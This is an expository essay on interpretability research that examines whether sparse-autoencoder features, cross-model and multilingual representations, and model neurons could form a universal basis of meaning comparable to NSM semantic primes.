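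The phrase "make sure" has its own entry in a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 entries. The most similar entries in the 768-entry dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. On tokens where the "make sure" entry is active, the larger dictionary's error is 0.29 higher than on other tokens, while the smaller dictionary's is 0.59 higher. The smaller dictionary therefore seems to miss the phrase rather than describe it in broader terms.

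Testing every combination of entries would take too long, so the team mostly relied on the cosine threshold of 0.7. By that rule, 657 of the larger dictionary's 1,536 entries (43%) were novel. Adding them all to the smaller dictionary cut its error by almost 10%. The larger dictionary's error is about 18% lower than the smaller one's original error, so roughly half of its advantage comes from new information and the rest from finer descriptions. Differences between training runs can't explain most of the novel entries, because only 6% of entries counted as novel between dictionaries of the same size.

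The team moved step by step from 768 entries to 12,288 by adding novel entries and then swapping the others, and the error fell on average with both the additions and the swaps. Across all eight dictionaries, it fell with every doubling in size, from 2.72 at 768 entries to 1.21 at 49,152 and 1.14 at 98,304. The gains shrank but didn't stop, so we can't assume that even the largest dictionary is complete.

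Some of the reconstruction features each resembled several entries in the smaller dictionary. This would be expected if the larger dictionary had replaced simple features with combinations of them. For example, nine coloured shapes can replace three colours and three shapes without adding any information.

The coloured shapes also show a weakness of the threshold. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular, an equal mixture of them has a cosine of 1/√2, or 0.71, with each, so it just passes as a reconstruction feature. An equal mixture of three perpendicular features, such as "large blue square", has a cosine of 0.58 with each and would count as novel, although it adds nothing new. Leask and colleagues found that adding entries below the threshold tended to reduce the error, which suggests that most were not such mixtures, but the 43% figure is still only an estimate.

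### Taking "Einstein" apart

If large dictionaries contain compounds, a second autoencoder should be able to find their parts. Leask and colleagues trained one on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary instead of on activations. It approximates each direction $d_i$ as a weighted sum of a few new directions $m_j$:

$$d_i \approx \sum_j g_{ij}\, m_j$$

The second-level dictionary has 2,304 entries and uses about four of them for each direction, so the average part occurs in about 85 features. A language model wrote descriptions of the parts, which the team then summarised:

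| Feature | Parts |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | famous people; German; science and scientists; electricity; space and astronomy; words starting with a capital E |
| Rugby | Ireland; sports leagues; activities and actions; playing sports; an initial R |
| Android operating system | operating systems; Californian cities; mobile phones |

Most of these parts are plausible associations, but "words starting with a capital E" isn't part of who Einstein was. It is useful to GPT-2 for predicting text, and it probably got into the feature through absorption. Since "Einstein" always starts with E, one entry can represent both the name and its first letter. The second dictionary then recovers the absorbed information, which is why *A is for Absorption* describes second-level dictionaries as a promising remedy.

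The parts explain 55% of the variance in the original directions. By a rough calculation, four parts from a dictionary of this size would explain perhaps a tenth of the variance in random directions, so the features do share a good deal of structure. But the unexplained 45% is large. Some of it may be noise, and some may be further parts. Some may also be whatever distinguishes Einstein from similar people, since the parts listed in the table, apart from the letter E, would describe Max Planck almost as well.

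To test whether the parts were meaningful, the team gave a language model, GPT-4o-mini, the descriptions of one feature's parts and asked it to choose the matching feature from five. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the parts are related to the feature, but weaker evidence that they make up its meaning, because the four wrong answers were chosen at random. The description "operating systems" alone would be enough to pick out Android from four unrelated topics. The model also wrote each description from features that contain the part, including the one it later had to identify, so the descriptions were not independent of the answers.

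The parts were very similar to the entries of an ordinary 3,072-entry dictionary. When the team replaced each part with the most similar entry from an ordinary dictionary and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction got only slightly worse. A feature in a large dictionary is therefore approximately a sum of features from a small one.

This shows that the large dictionary's entries aren't atomic, but it doesn't show that the small dictionary's entries are. The researchers chose the number 2,304, and a different choice would have given broader or narrower parts. The most accurate dictionary size also varied across eight tests in which a classifier could use only one entry, such as recognising the sentiment of product reviews. Leask and colleagues advise choosing the size to suit the task.

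### Training against compounds

In *MetaSAEs*, Matthew Levinson used a second-level dictionary to discourage compounds during training. He trained a main dictionary of 20,480 entries on GPT-2 Large, together with a second dictionary of 1,800 entries that tried to rebuild the main dictionary's directions. The main dictionary paid a penalty for each direction $d_i$ that the second could rebuild well:

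$$p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert d_i - \hat{d}_i \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $\hat{d}_i$ is the rebuilt direction, and σ sets how close it must be to the original to count as a match. The penalty is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and approaches 0 for a poor one. Training alternated between the two dictionaries, so the main one's entries kept moving away from whatever the second had learned.

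Levinson measured how often pairs of entries are active on the same tokens, beyond what chance would produce. This co-occurrence was 7.5% lower than in an ordinary dictionary. Levinson also scored interpretability by having a language model use a description of an entry to tell real examples from altered ones. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 is chance, the average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, an increase of 7.6%. But the reconstruction error increased by 9.3%. When Levinson ran GPT-2 on the reconstructions instead of the original activations, its prediction loss rose by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for the ordinary dictionary.

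The improvement in co-occurrence may be smaller than it looks. The new dictionary's average co-occurrence was about 0.00210, compared with 0.00227 for the ordinary dictionary used as the baseline. But four other ordinary dictionaries averaged 0.00215, and if they are comparable, the reduction from their average is only about 2%. A stronger penalty also made co-occurrence worse. The interpretability score rose on average, but only 51.6% of the matched pairs of entries improved.

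Even a larger reduction in co-occurrence would not show that the entries had become more atomic, because two simple concepts can occur together when the things they stand for do. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found that entries in dictionaries for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B co-occur in clusters that map out interpretable regions of activation space. Some co-occurrence is therefore information about the model that a dictionary should preserve.

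The penalty is higher for entries that are easier to rebuild, so it falls on shared parts as well as compounds. Suppose the main dictionary has entries for "German" and "Einstein", and the second dictionary has learned "German" as a part. The second dictionary can then rebuild the "German" entry perfectly, so that entry receives the maximum penalty. "Einstein" receives a smaller penalty because the second dictionary can't fully rebuild it.

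Levinson's examples suggest that the method is good at separating the senses of an ambiguous word. The ordinary dictionary had one entry for the word "too", and the new one had separate entries for "too hot" and "me too". On Gemma 2 9B, the method separated the cookies people eat from the ones that websites store. These are real improvements, but a browser cookie is still a complicated concept, and anyone defining it would have to mention computers, websites and storage. Separation doesn't always improve the scores either. The single entry for "too" scored 0.727, and the two that replaced it scored 0.681 and 0.174.

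Researchers have no agreed way to calculate whether a learned feature can be split. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it isn't mathematically well defined whether a learned dictionary captures the "semantic atoms" a model uses. Researchers have to rely on substitutes such as co-occurrence. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the average cosine between each entry and its nearest neighbour, and treats a high value as a sign of compounds. Both substitutes measure overlap, which can come from compounds or from other causes.

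### Do the parts resemble semantic primes?

The second-level dictionary for GPT-2 has 35 times as many entries as the linguists' list of primes, and the published parts look very different from primes. The closest is "activities and actions", which is near to DO. "Famous people" would need a paraphrase, perhaps with PEOPLE, KNOW and MANY. "Mobile phones" and "Californian cities" are further from the primes than many ordinary words are.

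Another difference is that NSM linguists include something in an explication only if it belongs to the meaning of the word, while the second dictionary finds whatever features have in common, which mixes meaning with spelling and facts about the world. Californian cities are part of "Android" presumably because Google, which develops it, is in California, but someone could understand the word perfectly without knowing that.

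No one seems to have published a systematic search for the 65 primes among the entries of a feature dictionary. The closest work is *Semantic Primes as Explanans for Emotion in Large Language Models* (2026), which reports that the primes can be recovered from the internal states of four models with between one and nine billion parameters. In one of the models, the researchers changed the activations along a direction built from primes. This controlled the emotion about three times as strongly and twice as selectively as the best direction based on appraisals, the judgements about an event that many psychologists use to explain emotions. The model also treated an explication as interchangeable with the emotion it defines.

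This is encouraging for NSM, but it doesn't show that primes are the model's basic units. Researchers can also find directions for many concepts that nobody considers primes, such as Arabic script and the letter S. A stronger test would take words that are as common as the primes but that NSM linguists can define, and check whether their directions can be built from those for the primes but not the reverse. The steering result is better evidence because it compares primes with a rival set of concepts. However, it covers only emotions, and NSM explications of emotions rely heavily on a few primes such as FEEL, THINK, GOOD and BAD.

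Absorption would make the primes harder to find in feature dictionaries. The primes include some of the most general concepts, and many other concepts imply them. For example, every teacher, dentist and physicist is SOMEONE. If the entry for "short" can absorb "starts with S", thousands of entries for kinds of people could absorb SOMEONE, and the dictionary might have no clear entry for it. Failing to find a prime in a dictionary would therefore not show that the model lacks the concept. A second-level dictionary would be a better place to look, since it can recover parts that the first has absorbed.

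### Sums and sentences

Even if every part of a feature were a semantic prime, the breakdown would not be an explication, because an explication consists of sentences in which each prime has a grammatical role, while a breakdown is a weighted sum whose terms can be added in any order.

The sentences "I know that you want this" and "you know that I want this" describe different situations, but both contain the primes I, YOU, KNOW, WANT and THIS, so adding the directions for these primes gives the same result for both. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" also have identical parts. Giving the biter a larger weight would distinguish them, but the weight would then no longer measure how strongly a concept is present.

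The breakdown of "Einstein" also leaves out how its parts are related. "Science and scientists" and "German" could describe a scientist from Germany or a scientist who studies the German language. The sum for Android doesn't include the fact that the operating system runs on the phones. Readers fill in that relation because they already know what Android is. An explication has to include such relations, and it uses sentence frames such as "someone did something to someone else" to express them.

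*Faithful by Definition* (Xing and Cambria, 2026) describes a program that uses explications as sentences. To analyse the emotion in a text about an event, its parser first translates the text into an explication. The aim is to make the explanation part of the computation, whereas other systems add one afterwards. But the program's designers built NSM into it, so it doesn't show whether language models represent anything similar on their own.

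The objection is weaker for a whole model than for a single feature. A language model has a separate activation for each token, so it doesn't need to represent "dog bites man" as a single sum. But to answer "who was bitten?", it must still connect "man" with the right role somewhere. Cognitive scientists call this binding and have argued about it since long before modern language models. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn claimed that neural networks are inherently limited in expressing such relations.

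### How a network could represent who bit whom

Paul Smolensky proposed an answer in 1990. Each concept and each role gets its own vector, and the network multiplies them to form a grid of numbers called a tensor product. Suppose that "dog" is (1, 0), "man" is (0, 1), the role of biter is (1, 0) and the role of bitten is (0, 1). Multiplying a concept by a role gives a table with a row for each number in the concept's vector and a column for each number in the role's. Adding the two products for each sentence gives

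$$\text{dog bites man} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{man bites dog} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The same concepts produce different tables. Multiplying each table by the vector for the biter, (1, 0), identifies who did the biting. The first table gives (1, 0), the vector for the dog, and the second gives (0, 1), the vector for the man.

The drawback is size. The product of two vectors of 768 numbers has 589,824 numbers, far too many for GPT-2 Small's activation. Later researchers therefore compressed the product, at the cost of some accuracy. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a cheaper alternative that stays within the original space. Two fixed matrices, *A* and *B*, transform the vectors before the network adds them:

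$$r = A\,x + B\,y$$

If *x* represents the biter and *y* the one bitten, swapping dog and man changes the result, because each vector is then multiplied by the other matrix. Wattenberg and Viégas note that a language model's attention layers do something similar when they copy information from one token to another.

A third possibility is that the model tags tokens that belong together. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found evidence in 2023 that some language models do this by giving the tokens similar values in a small part of the activation. If "dog" and "biter" carried one tag and "man" and "bitten" another, the model could match each noun to its role. The tags would have no meaning of their own.

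There is good evidence that language models represent thematic roles, such as who acts and who is acted on, but less evidence about how they do so. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) compared models' activations for sentences with those for formal descriptions of their meaning. Matching pairs were more similar than mismatched ones, even in a comparison where a model that ignored word order would have done no better than chance. Word representations also correlated with thematic roles. BLOOM, an older and weaker model, did little better than chance, so the ability may depend on how capable the model is.

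Work on mechanisms has produced mixed results, according to Wattenberg and Viégas. There are signs of tensor products in recurrent networks, an older type of language model, but a search in CLIP, which matches images with captions, found little evidence of them. Another study traced a circuit in a language model that seems to use a token's position as a pointer to information elsewhere in the text. In BERT, an early language model, the distance between two words in a grammatical tree can be read from the distance between their transformed vectors. Distance alone can't distinguish "the dog bites the man" from "the man bites the dog", since both nouns are one step from "bites" in either sentence.

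The mechanism affects what a feature dictionary would contain. The two matrices would produce the duplicate entries mentioned earlier, one for each role. Compressed tensor products could combine any two concepts, so a thousand concepts would have up to a million combinations, many of them too rare for the autoencoder to learn. Bricken and colleagues' dictionary may contain some of these combinations, since it had no single entry for English prepositions but had separate ones for prepositions in scientific text and in discussions of poetry. With tags, the dictionary might show nothing useful, because a tag's value could be different in every text.

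Wattenberg and Viégas suggest testing for duplicates by looking for a single matrix that turns many of the entries for one role into the corresponding entries for another. Such a matrix should exist if the dictionary lists the same concepts once for each role. If researchers found one, they could replace the duplicates with a shorter list of concepts and a rule for assigning roles, which is closer to how NSM linguists combine primes with grammar.

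## Do different models and languages share features?

A universal basis would have to recur in models with different designs and training data, and in every language those models can read. Researchers have mostly compared models by the distances between each model's representations, because these are much easier to compare than features, but two models with the same distances can have different features.

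### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows that objects cast on a wall. Images and texts are like those shadows, and a network that has to account for enough of them should end up representing the world that produced them.

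To compare vision models with language models, the team used images from Wikipedia and their captions. The vectors of two models have different coordinates, so the team first compared the items within each model, using the inner product of every pair:

$$K(i,j) = f(x_i) \cdot f(x_j)$$

The alignment score compares two lists for each image. One contains the *k* images that the vision model represents as most similar to it, and the other contains the *k* images whose captions the language model places closest to that image's caption. The score is the share of images that appear in both lists, averaged over all images. If *k* is 10 and three images appear in both lists, the score for that image is 0.3. Better language models had higher alignment scores. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks were more similar to one another.

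Huh and colleagues suggest that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a single task, and that larger networks are more likely to find a representation that works for many. They add that models trained on different kinds of sensory data may never converge completely, since touch, for example, conveys an object's shape but not its colour.

Other researchers had reported convergence using measures that use all the distances at once, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA). Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that such measures favor large models for two reasons unrelated to meaning. When vectors have many dimensions and there are few examples, even unrelated sets of vectors get a positive score. Researchers also usually report the best score over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from (1,600 for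 two 40-layer models, compared with 144 for two 12-layer models).

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the images, then repeated the whole calculation many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. This gives a threshold τ that unrelated data exceed only 5% of the time. The corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right)$$

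so a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the quality of the language model fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the overlap of nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. Chance overlap depends only on the number of neighbours and examples (about 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,024 items), so wider models gain no advantage. The models increasingly agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart they were. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

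Whether convergence is confined to neighbourhoods is still disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting for taking the maximum over layers can itself remove the trend in CKA, so the overall geometry may be converging after all. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. A neighbour list records only which items are closest, whereas CKA also depends on how similar they are, so the difference between their results doesn't prove that only neighbourhoods converge.

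*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical objection that some of the apparent alignment may be spurious correlation, and that even real alignment wouldn't show that the models represent a single underlying reality. The first point applies better to CKA than to neighbour overlap, which still showed alignment after the shuffling. The second seems right to me, since models could also become alike because people photograph and write about the same things. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) considers the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but acknowledges that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to.

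### Translating embeddings without a dictionary

An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, which search systems use to find texts with similar content. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a program, vec2vec, to translate one embedding model's vectors into another's without any examples of matching pairs. They trained it on vectors of a million short texts from each model, and no text appeared in both sets.

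The program maps vectors from both models into a shared space and from there into either model. Four conditions guide its training:

- A second network tries to tell translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to fool it.
- A vector that goes into the shared space and back to its own model should be unchanged.
- So should a vector that the program translates into the other model and back.
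- Two texts that are similar before translation should be equally similar afterwards.

A program could fool the second network with realistic vectors that belong to the wrong texts. The other conditions rule out many such solutions.

The team tested each translated vector by checking whether it was closer to the correct text's vector than to 8,191 others. Across 20 combinations of models, it was closer 82% to 100% of the time. Six of these combinations are weak evidence because they pair E5, GTE and Stella with each other, and those models' vectors matched at least 99% of the time without translation. All three models are built on BERT and probably still share much of its coordinate system. The other 14 results are impressive because almost none of those vectors matched without translation, and standard matching algorithms also failed, even though they had the full list of target vectors.

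The translations were much less accurate on hospital records, a kind of text absent from the training data. Accuracy often fell below 15%. For translations from the model GTR to E5, it fell from 84% to 1%, while the average cosine similarity to the correct vector barely changed, from 0.83 to 0.82. Patient records are probably so similar that even a small error in translation leads to the wrong record. The method is also unstable, so the team trained it from several starting points and kept the best result.

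Jha and colleagues conclude that a strong version of the Platonic hypothesis holds for models with the same training objective and type of data. Gröger and colleagues found weaker agreement, but they compared text with images, so the two results are compatible. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear transformations for the translation.

### The same distances in a different basis

Even perfect translation wouldn't show that two models have the same basic concepts. Suppose that a model represents "dog" as (1, 0), "robot" as (0, 1) and "robot dog" as (0.8, 0.6). The inner products are 0.8 for "dog" and "robot dog", 0.6 for "robot" and "robot dog", and 0 for "dog" and "robot". A second model has the same arrangement, rotated by about 37 degrees:

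| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| robot dog | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.28, 0.96) |
| robot | (0, 1) | (−0.6, 0.8) |

The inner products are unchanged. For example, the inner product of "dog" and "robot dog" is still 0.8 × 0.28 + 0.6 × 0.96 = 0.8. The distances and nearest neighbours are therefore also the same, and any measure based on them gives a perfect score. But only the first model's axes stand for particular concepts, "dog" and "robot".

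A translator could learn the rotation and undo it, so that "dog" in one model lined up with "dog" in the other. But the same rotation maps any pair of axes in the first model to some pair in the second, so it is no reason to choose "dog" and "robot" as the basic units. Translation would work just as well if neither model had a preferred basis. Researchers have to compare the features themselves to find out whether models share them.

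### Matching features across models

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the same texts through two models and paired each feature in one with the feature in the other whose activity correlated best with it. They then discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or padding, pairs whose five strongest tokens shared no words, and pairs whose partner feature was also matched to other features. These filters typically left 20% of the pairs.

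Next, they asked whether the paired features were arranged in similar ways. One of their measures, SVCCA, finds the weighted combinations of coordinates in the two spaces that correlate most strongly, so rotating either space doesn't change the score. For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they paired the same features at random. A second measure, which compares the distances between features in one model with those in the other, gave only 0.195, against about 0.0004 for random pairs. The arrangements are clearly related, but the distances match only loosely.

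Some groups of concepts matched better than the full set of features. Between two small Pythia models, 24 emotion features scored 0.83, compared with 0.15 when the same features were paired at random. Country features scored 0.72 between the Pythia models but only 0.39 between two Gemma models, which was not significantly better than chance.

The filters keep the pairs most likely to match, so the 0.70 figure is weak evidence about the other 80% of the dictionary. The 20% figure is also a poor estimate of how many features the models share, because two features could represent the same concept even if their top five tokens have no word in common. The team also found that parts of the dictionaries didn't match at all, but could not tell whether the models lacked those features or the autoencoders had missed them.

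Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared models with different architectures. Pythia 160M is a transformer, the usual design, which looks back at earlier tokens through attention. Mamba 130M has no attention and instead carries a summary of the text forward from token to token. The team trained a dictionary for every layer of both models and ran a million tokens through them. For each Pythia feature, they recorded its highest correlation with any Mamba feature, and they made the same calculation for three other comparisons:

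| What the team compared with Pythia's features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New dictionaries for the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| Dictionaries for a Pythia model with another seed | 0.76 |
| Dictionaries for Mamba | 0.74 |
| Neurons of the two models, instead of features | near 0 |

Most of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1 appears even when only the dictionary's training differs, as the disagreement between seeds would suggest. Switching to a different architecture lowers the average by only 0.02 more than switching to a new Pythia model. Over 30% of Pythia's features had a match above 0.95. Picking the best of many candidates inflates these scores, but it can't be the main reason they are high, because the team did the same with neurons and found almost no matches.

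However, the closest matches, with correlations near 1, were typically features that responded to a single token, such as a prefix, a digit or a punctuation mark. More abstract features mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and people could rarely interpret features with correlations below about 0.2. Both models had learned from the same text and used the same tokenizer. Any model that reads the token "ing" has to represent it somehow, so finding an "ing" feature in both is weak evidence for a shared basis of meaning.

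Researchers can avoid matching entries between dictionaries by training one dictionary on several models at once. Lan and colleagues mention two such designs, crosscoders and universal sparse autoencoders. In a crosscoder, each entry has a single weight for a given token but a separate direction in each model. An entry is shared if its direction is long in both models, and specific to one model if its direction is close to zero in the other. This establishes which entries correspond, but a joint dictionary can still learn the same compound for both models.

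### Shared features in several languages

A multilingual model makes the comparison easier, because its activations for every language have the same coordinates and a single dictionary covers them all. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. This is related to a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the outputs of a model's feed-forward layers instead of reconstructing an activation.

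The model appeared to use the same three groups of features in all three languages, for smallness, opposites and largeness, along with features that tracked the language. Of the 27 features the team had classed as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 were influential enough to appear in the team's simplified diagrams for all three, so the languages share much, but not all, of the mechanism.

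The team tested this by replacing the features for opposites with synonym features taken from an English prompt. The model then produced a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. Replacing the features for smallness with features for heat produced the opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language, and replacing the features that tracked the language changed the language of the answer. These experiments are stronger evidence than overlap alone because they show that the features affect what the model does. But the synonym features had to be about four times as active as normal for the swap to work. The team also says that its diagrams give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it has tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

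In a broader test, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, translated paragraphs into French and Chinese and measured how many features were active for both versions. In the middle layers, translations shared far more features than unrelated paragraphs did. They shared few in the first and last layers, which deal with particular words. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, especially between languages with different writing systems. The researchers take the shared features as a sign of "a degree of conceptual universality". In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) similarly found common feature directions for grammatical concepts in languages of very different types.

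### One language in two scripts

Serbian is useful for separating meaning from form because people write it in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a simple rule converts one into the other. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, along with paraphrases that native speakers had checked. For each sentence, Karne recorded which features of Gemma 3 27B were active at the last token. The overlap of two such sets is their Jaccard index:

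$$J = \frac{\text{number of features active in both}}{\text{number of features active in at least one}}$$

The averages over all layers were as follows:

| Comparison | What differs | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | script | 0.73 |
| English sentence and English paraphrase | wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | language | 0.50 |
| English sentence and Russian paraphrase | script, language and wording | 0.39 |
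| English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | everything, including meaning | 0.13 |

The dictionaries had between 10 and 20 active features at a time. If each sentence activates 15, an overlap of 0.39 means that they share about eight, and 0.13 means three or four. The overlap between the English sentences and the Russian paraphrases peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. Shared meaning therefore accounts for a substantial part of the active features, but on average more than half of the features active in either sentence are active in only one.

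Karne then tested individual features. He selected those that were active for both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose automatically written labels described content, such as "political leaders". If the label is right, the feature should also be active for the same sentence in another form. The table shows how often it was not:

| Form of the sentence | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
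| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin letters | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic letters | 21.3% | 34.6% |

A feature labeled "Olympic athletes", for example, did not activate on a sentence about a visually impaired skier in Cyrillic, but did when the same sentence was in Latin letters. The comparison with English and Russian is somewhat biased against Serbian, because Karne chose features that were already active in those two languages. The comparison between the Serbian scripts has no such bias, and the two versions have exactly the same meaning.

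The model may still represent the meaning when the athlete feature fails to fire. Karne notes that a more general feature may fire instead, and a narrower one for athletes in Cyrillic text could also have replaced it. Either way, someone who relied on the label to find every mention of athletes would miss some.

### Is English the common language?

Languages might share features because English dominates the training data, rather than because meaning is universal. A model that learns mostly from English text might convert everything into English, work in English and translate the result back. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) describe the main evidence for this in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. Wendler and colleagues read a model's middle layers as if they were its last, and found that these layers predicted English words before words in the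 language of the answer. Schut and colleagues found that representations were closest to English whatever the input language.

Lindsey and colleagues found something similar in Claude. The shared features for largeness promoted "large" and "big" more directly than they promoted the equivalent words in other languages, which relied more on language-specific features. They conclude that the features are multilingual but that English is the default output.

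The amount of training text could also explain Karne's results. English makes up roughly 40–45% of web pages in a large public collection, Russian 6–7% and Serbian less than 0.3%, and Serbian is more often written in Latin letters than in Cyrillic. The miss rates follow the same order. However, Karne didn't vary the training data, and Serbian may have been just as rare in the text used to train the dictionaries, so the dictionaries could have caused the misses instead of the model.

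Harrasse and colleagues did vary the data. They trained small models on five languages, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text, and another model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English at all. For each feature, they calculated the share $p_l$ of its active passages that were in language *l*, and then the entropy

$$H = -\sum_l p_l \log p_l$$

which they rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With five languages, a feature that is active equally often in all of them scores 1, one that is active in a single language scores 0, and one that divides its activity equally between two scores 0.43.

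In every 12-layer model, the average score rose in the middle layers and fell towards the end. The model trained without English had the same pattern, with its peak in layers 5 and 6, even though it couldn't have been translating into English. Harrasse and colleagues conclude that the shared space is a property of the architecture. That goes further than the evidence, because the 4-layer models didn't show the pattern, and French and German are related languages that made up half of the English-free data. The score also measures where a feature is active, not what it means, so a feature for numerals could score 1.

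Both explanations are partly right. These experiments show that models can form shared features without English, but English still seems to affect which words a model produces by default, and perhaps how reliably the shared features work in other languages.

But shared features are not yet evidence for the universal meanings that NSM linguists propose. A model could learn to treat two words as equivalent because translators do, even if speakers use them somewhat differently, as the comparisons of human vocabularies suggest they do. The languages in these detailed tests also have large written literatures. NSM linguists have checked their primes in languages such as Yankunytjatjara and Kalam, where the claim of universality is most likely to fail, but a language model will have seen very little text in either.

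### Separating meaning from word forms

If meaning survives translation and form does not, researchers could isolate meaning by keeping only the features that a text shares with its translations. O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde (2025), in *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this with descriptions of categories such as "author". They measured how well the similarity between two categories' features correlated with whether the categories, taken from different databases, were equivalent. With short descriptions, the correlation rose from 0.09 for English alone to 0.39 after they averaged the features shared with a French translation. With longer descriptions, it rose only from 0.18 to 0.20. The three features that remained for one description of "author" had labels about numerical outputs, the token "N" and the token "Sant", which suggests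 that a feature can be active in both languages without representing the concept described.

Word forms are prominent in feature dictionaries partly because of how the dictionaries are trained. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) point out that ordinary training treats every token as an isolated example. In a sentence about photosynthesis, the topic stays the same from one token to the next while the word and its grammatical role change. Ordinary training doesn't reward an autoencoder for recognizing the topic consistently, and the sparsity penalty often favors entries that combine the topic with a particular word.

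Bhalla and colleagues therefore start from a Matryoshka autoencoder, in which the first 20% of the entries have to reconstruct the activation by themselves, and add a term to the loss that applies only to this first group. Let $z_t^{(i)}$ be that group's weights for a token in text *i*, and $z_{t-1}^{(i)}$ its weights for the token before. With *s* for cosine similarity and *N* texts in a batch, the main part of the term is

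$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{s(z_t^{(i)},\, z_{t-1}^{(i)})}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s(z_t^{(i)},\, z_{t-1}^{(j)})}}$$

The term is small when a token resembles its predecessor more than tokens from other texts. With two texts, if the similarity is 1 within each text and 0 between them, the fraction is *e*/(*e* + 1), or 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the entries are the same for every token in both texts, the fraction is 0.5 and the loss rises to 0.69. To lower the loss, an entry therefore has to stay active within a text and differ between texts, so an entry that is always active doesn't help.

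The team tested the dictionaries on exam questions, using simple classifiers to predict each question's subject, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. On Gemma 2 2B, the new dictionaries were much better than ordinary ones at predicting the subject and the question, and about as good at predicting the part of speech. Their success at identifying the question is unsurprising, since the training rewards similar weights for neighbouring tokens. Predicting the subject is a better test, because it requires different questions on the same subject to have something in common.

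However, the topic is what stays constant through a passage, and much of meaning is more local. "Not", "because" and "want", which all express semantic primes, matter at particular points in a sentence. The new loss would push their features out of the first group and into the other 80%, along with those for capital letters and plural endings. Temporal sparse autoencoders may be good at finding what a text is about, but anyone searching for the primes would have to look in both groups.

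## Are a model's own neurons a better basis?

Feature dictionaries differ partly because researchers have to train a second network to get them, and that network's seed, size and sparsity penalty all affect which features it learns. A model's neurons are already part of the model, so they are the same for everyone who studies it. Most interpretability researchers nevertheless moved away from neurons because each one seemed to respond to many unrelated things. In 2026, several teams argued that the field had given up on neurons too early.

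### A dictionary that comes with the model

Neurons belong to a model's feed-forward (MLP) layers. In most recent models, such a layer takes an activation *x* and adds to it the sum

$$\sum_i a_i\, w_i, \qquad a_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)$$

Here $g_i$, $u_i$ and $w_i$ are the weights of neuron *i*, and $a_i$ is how strongly it fires. SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. It is close to zero for strongly negative inputs, so the first factor acts as a gate. When the gate is open, the neuron adds a positive or negative multiple of $w_i$, depending on the sign of the second factor. Researchers call these two cases the neuron's poles and often label them separately.

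A layer's neurons add up fixed directions with varying weights, as a sparse autoencoder's decoder does. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons that add to an activation of 4,096 numbers, so it already contains a kind of dictionary with more entries than dimensions.

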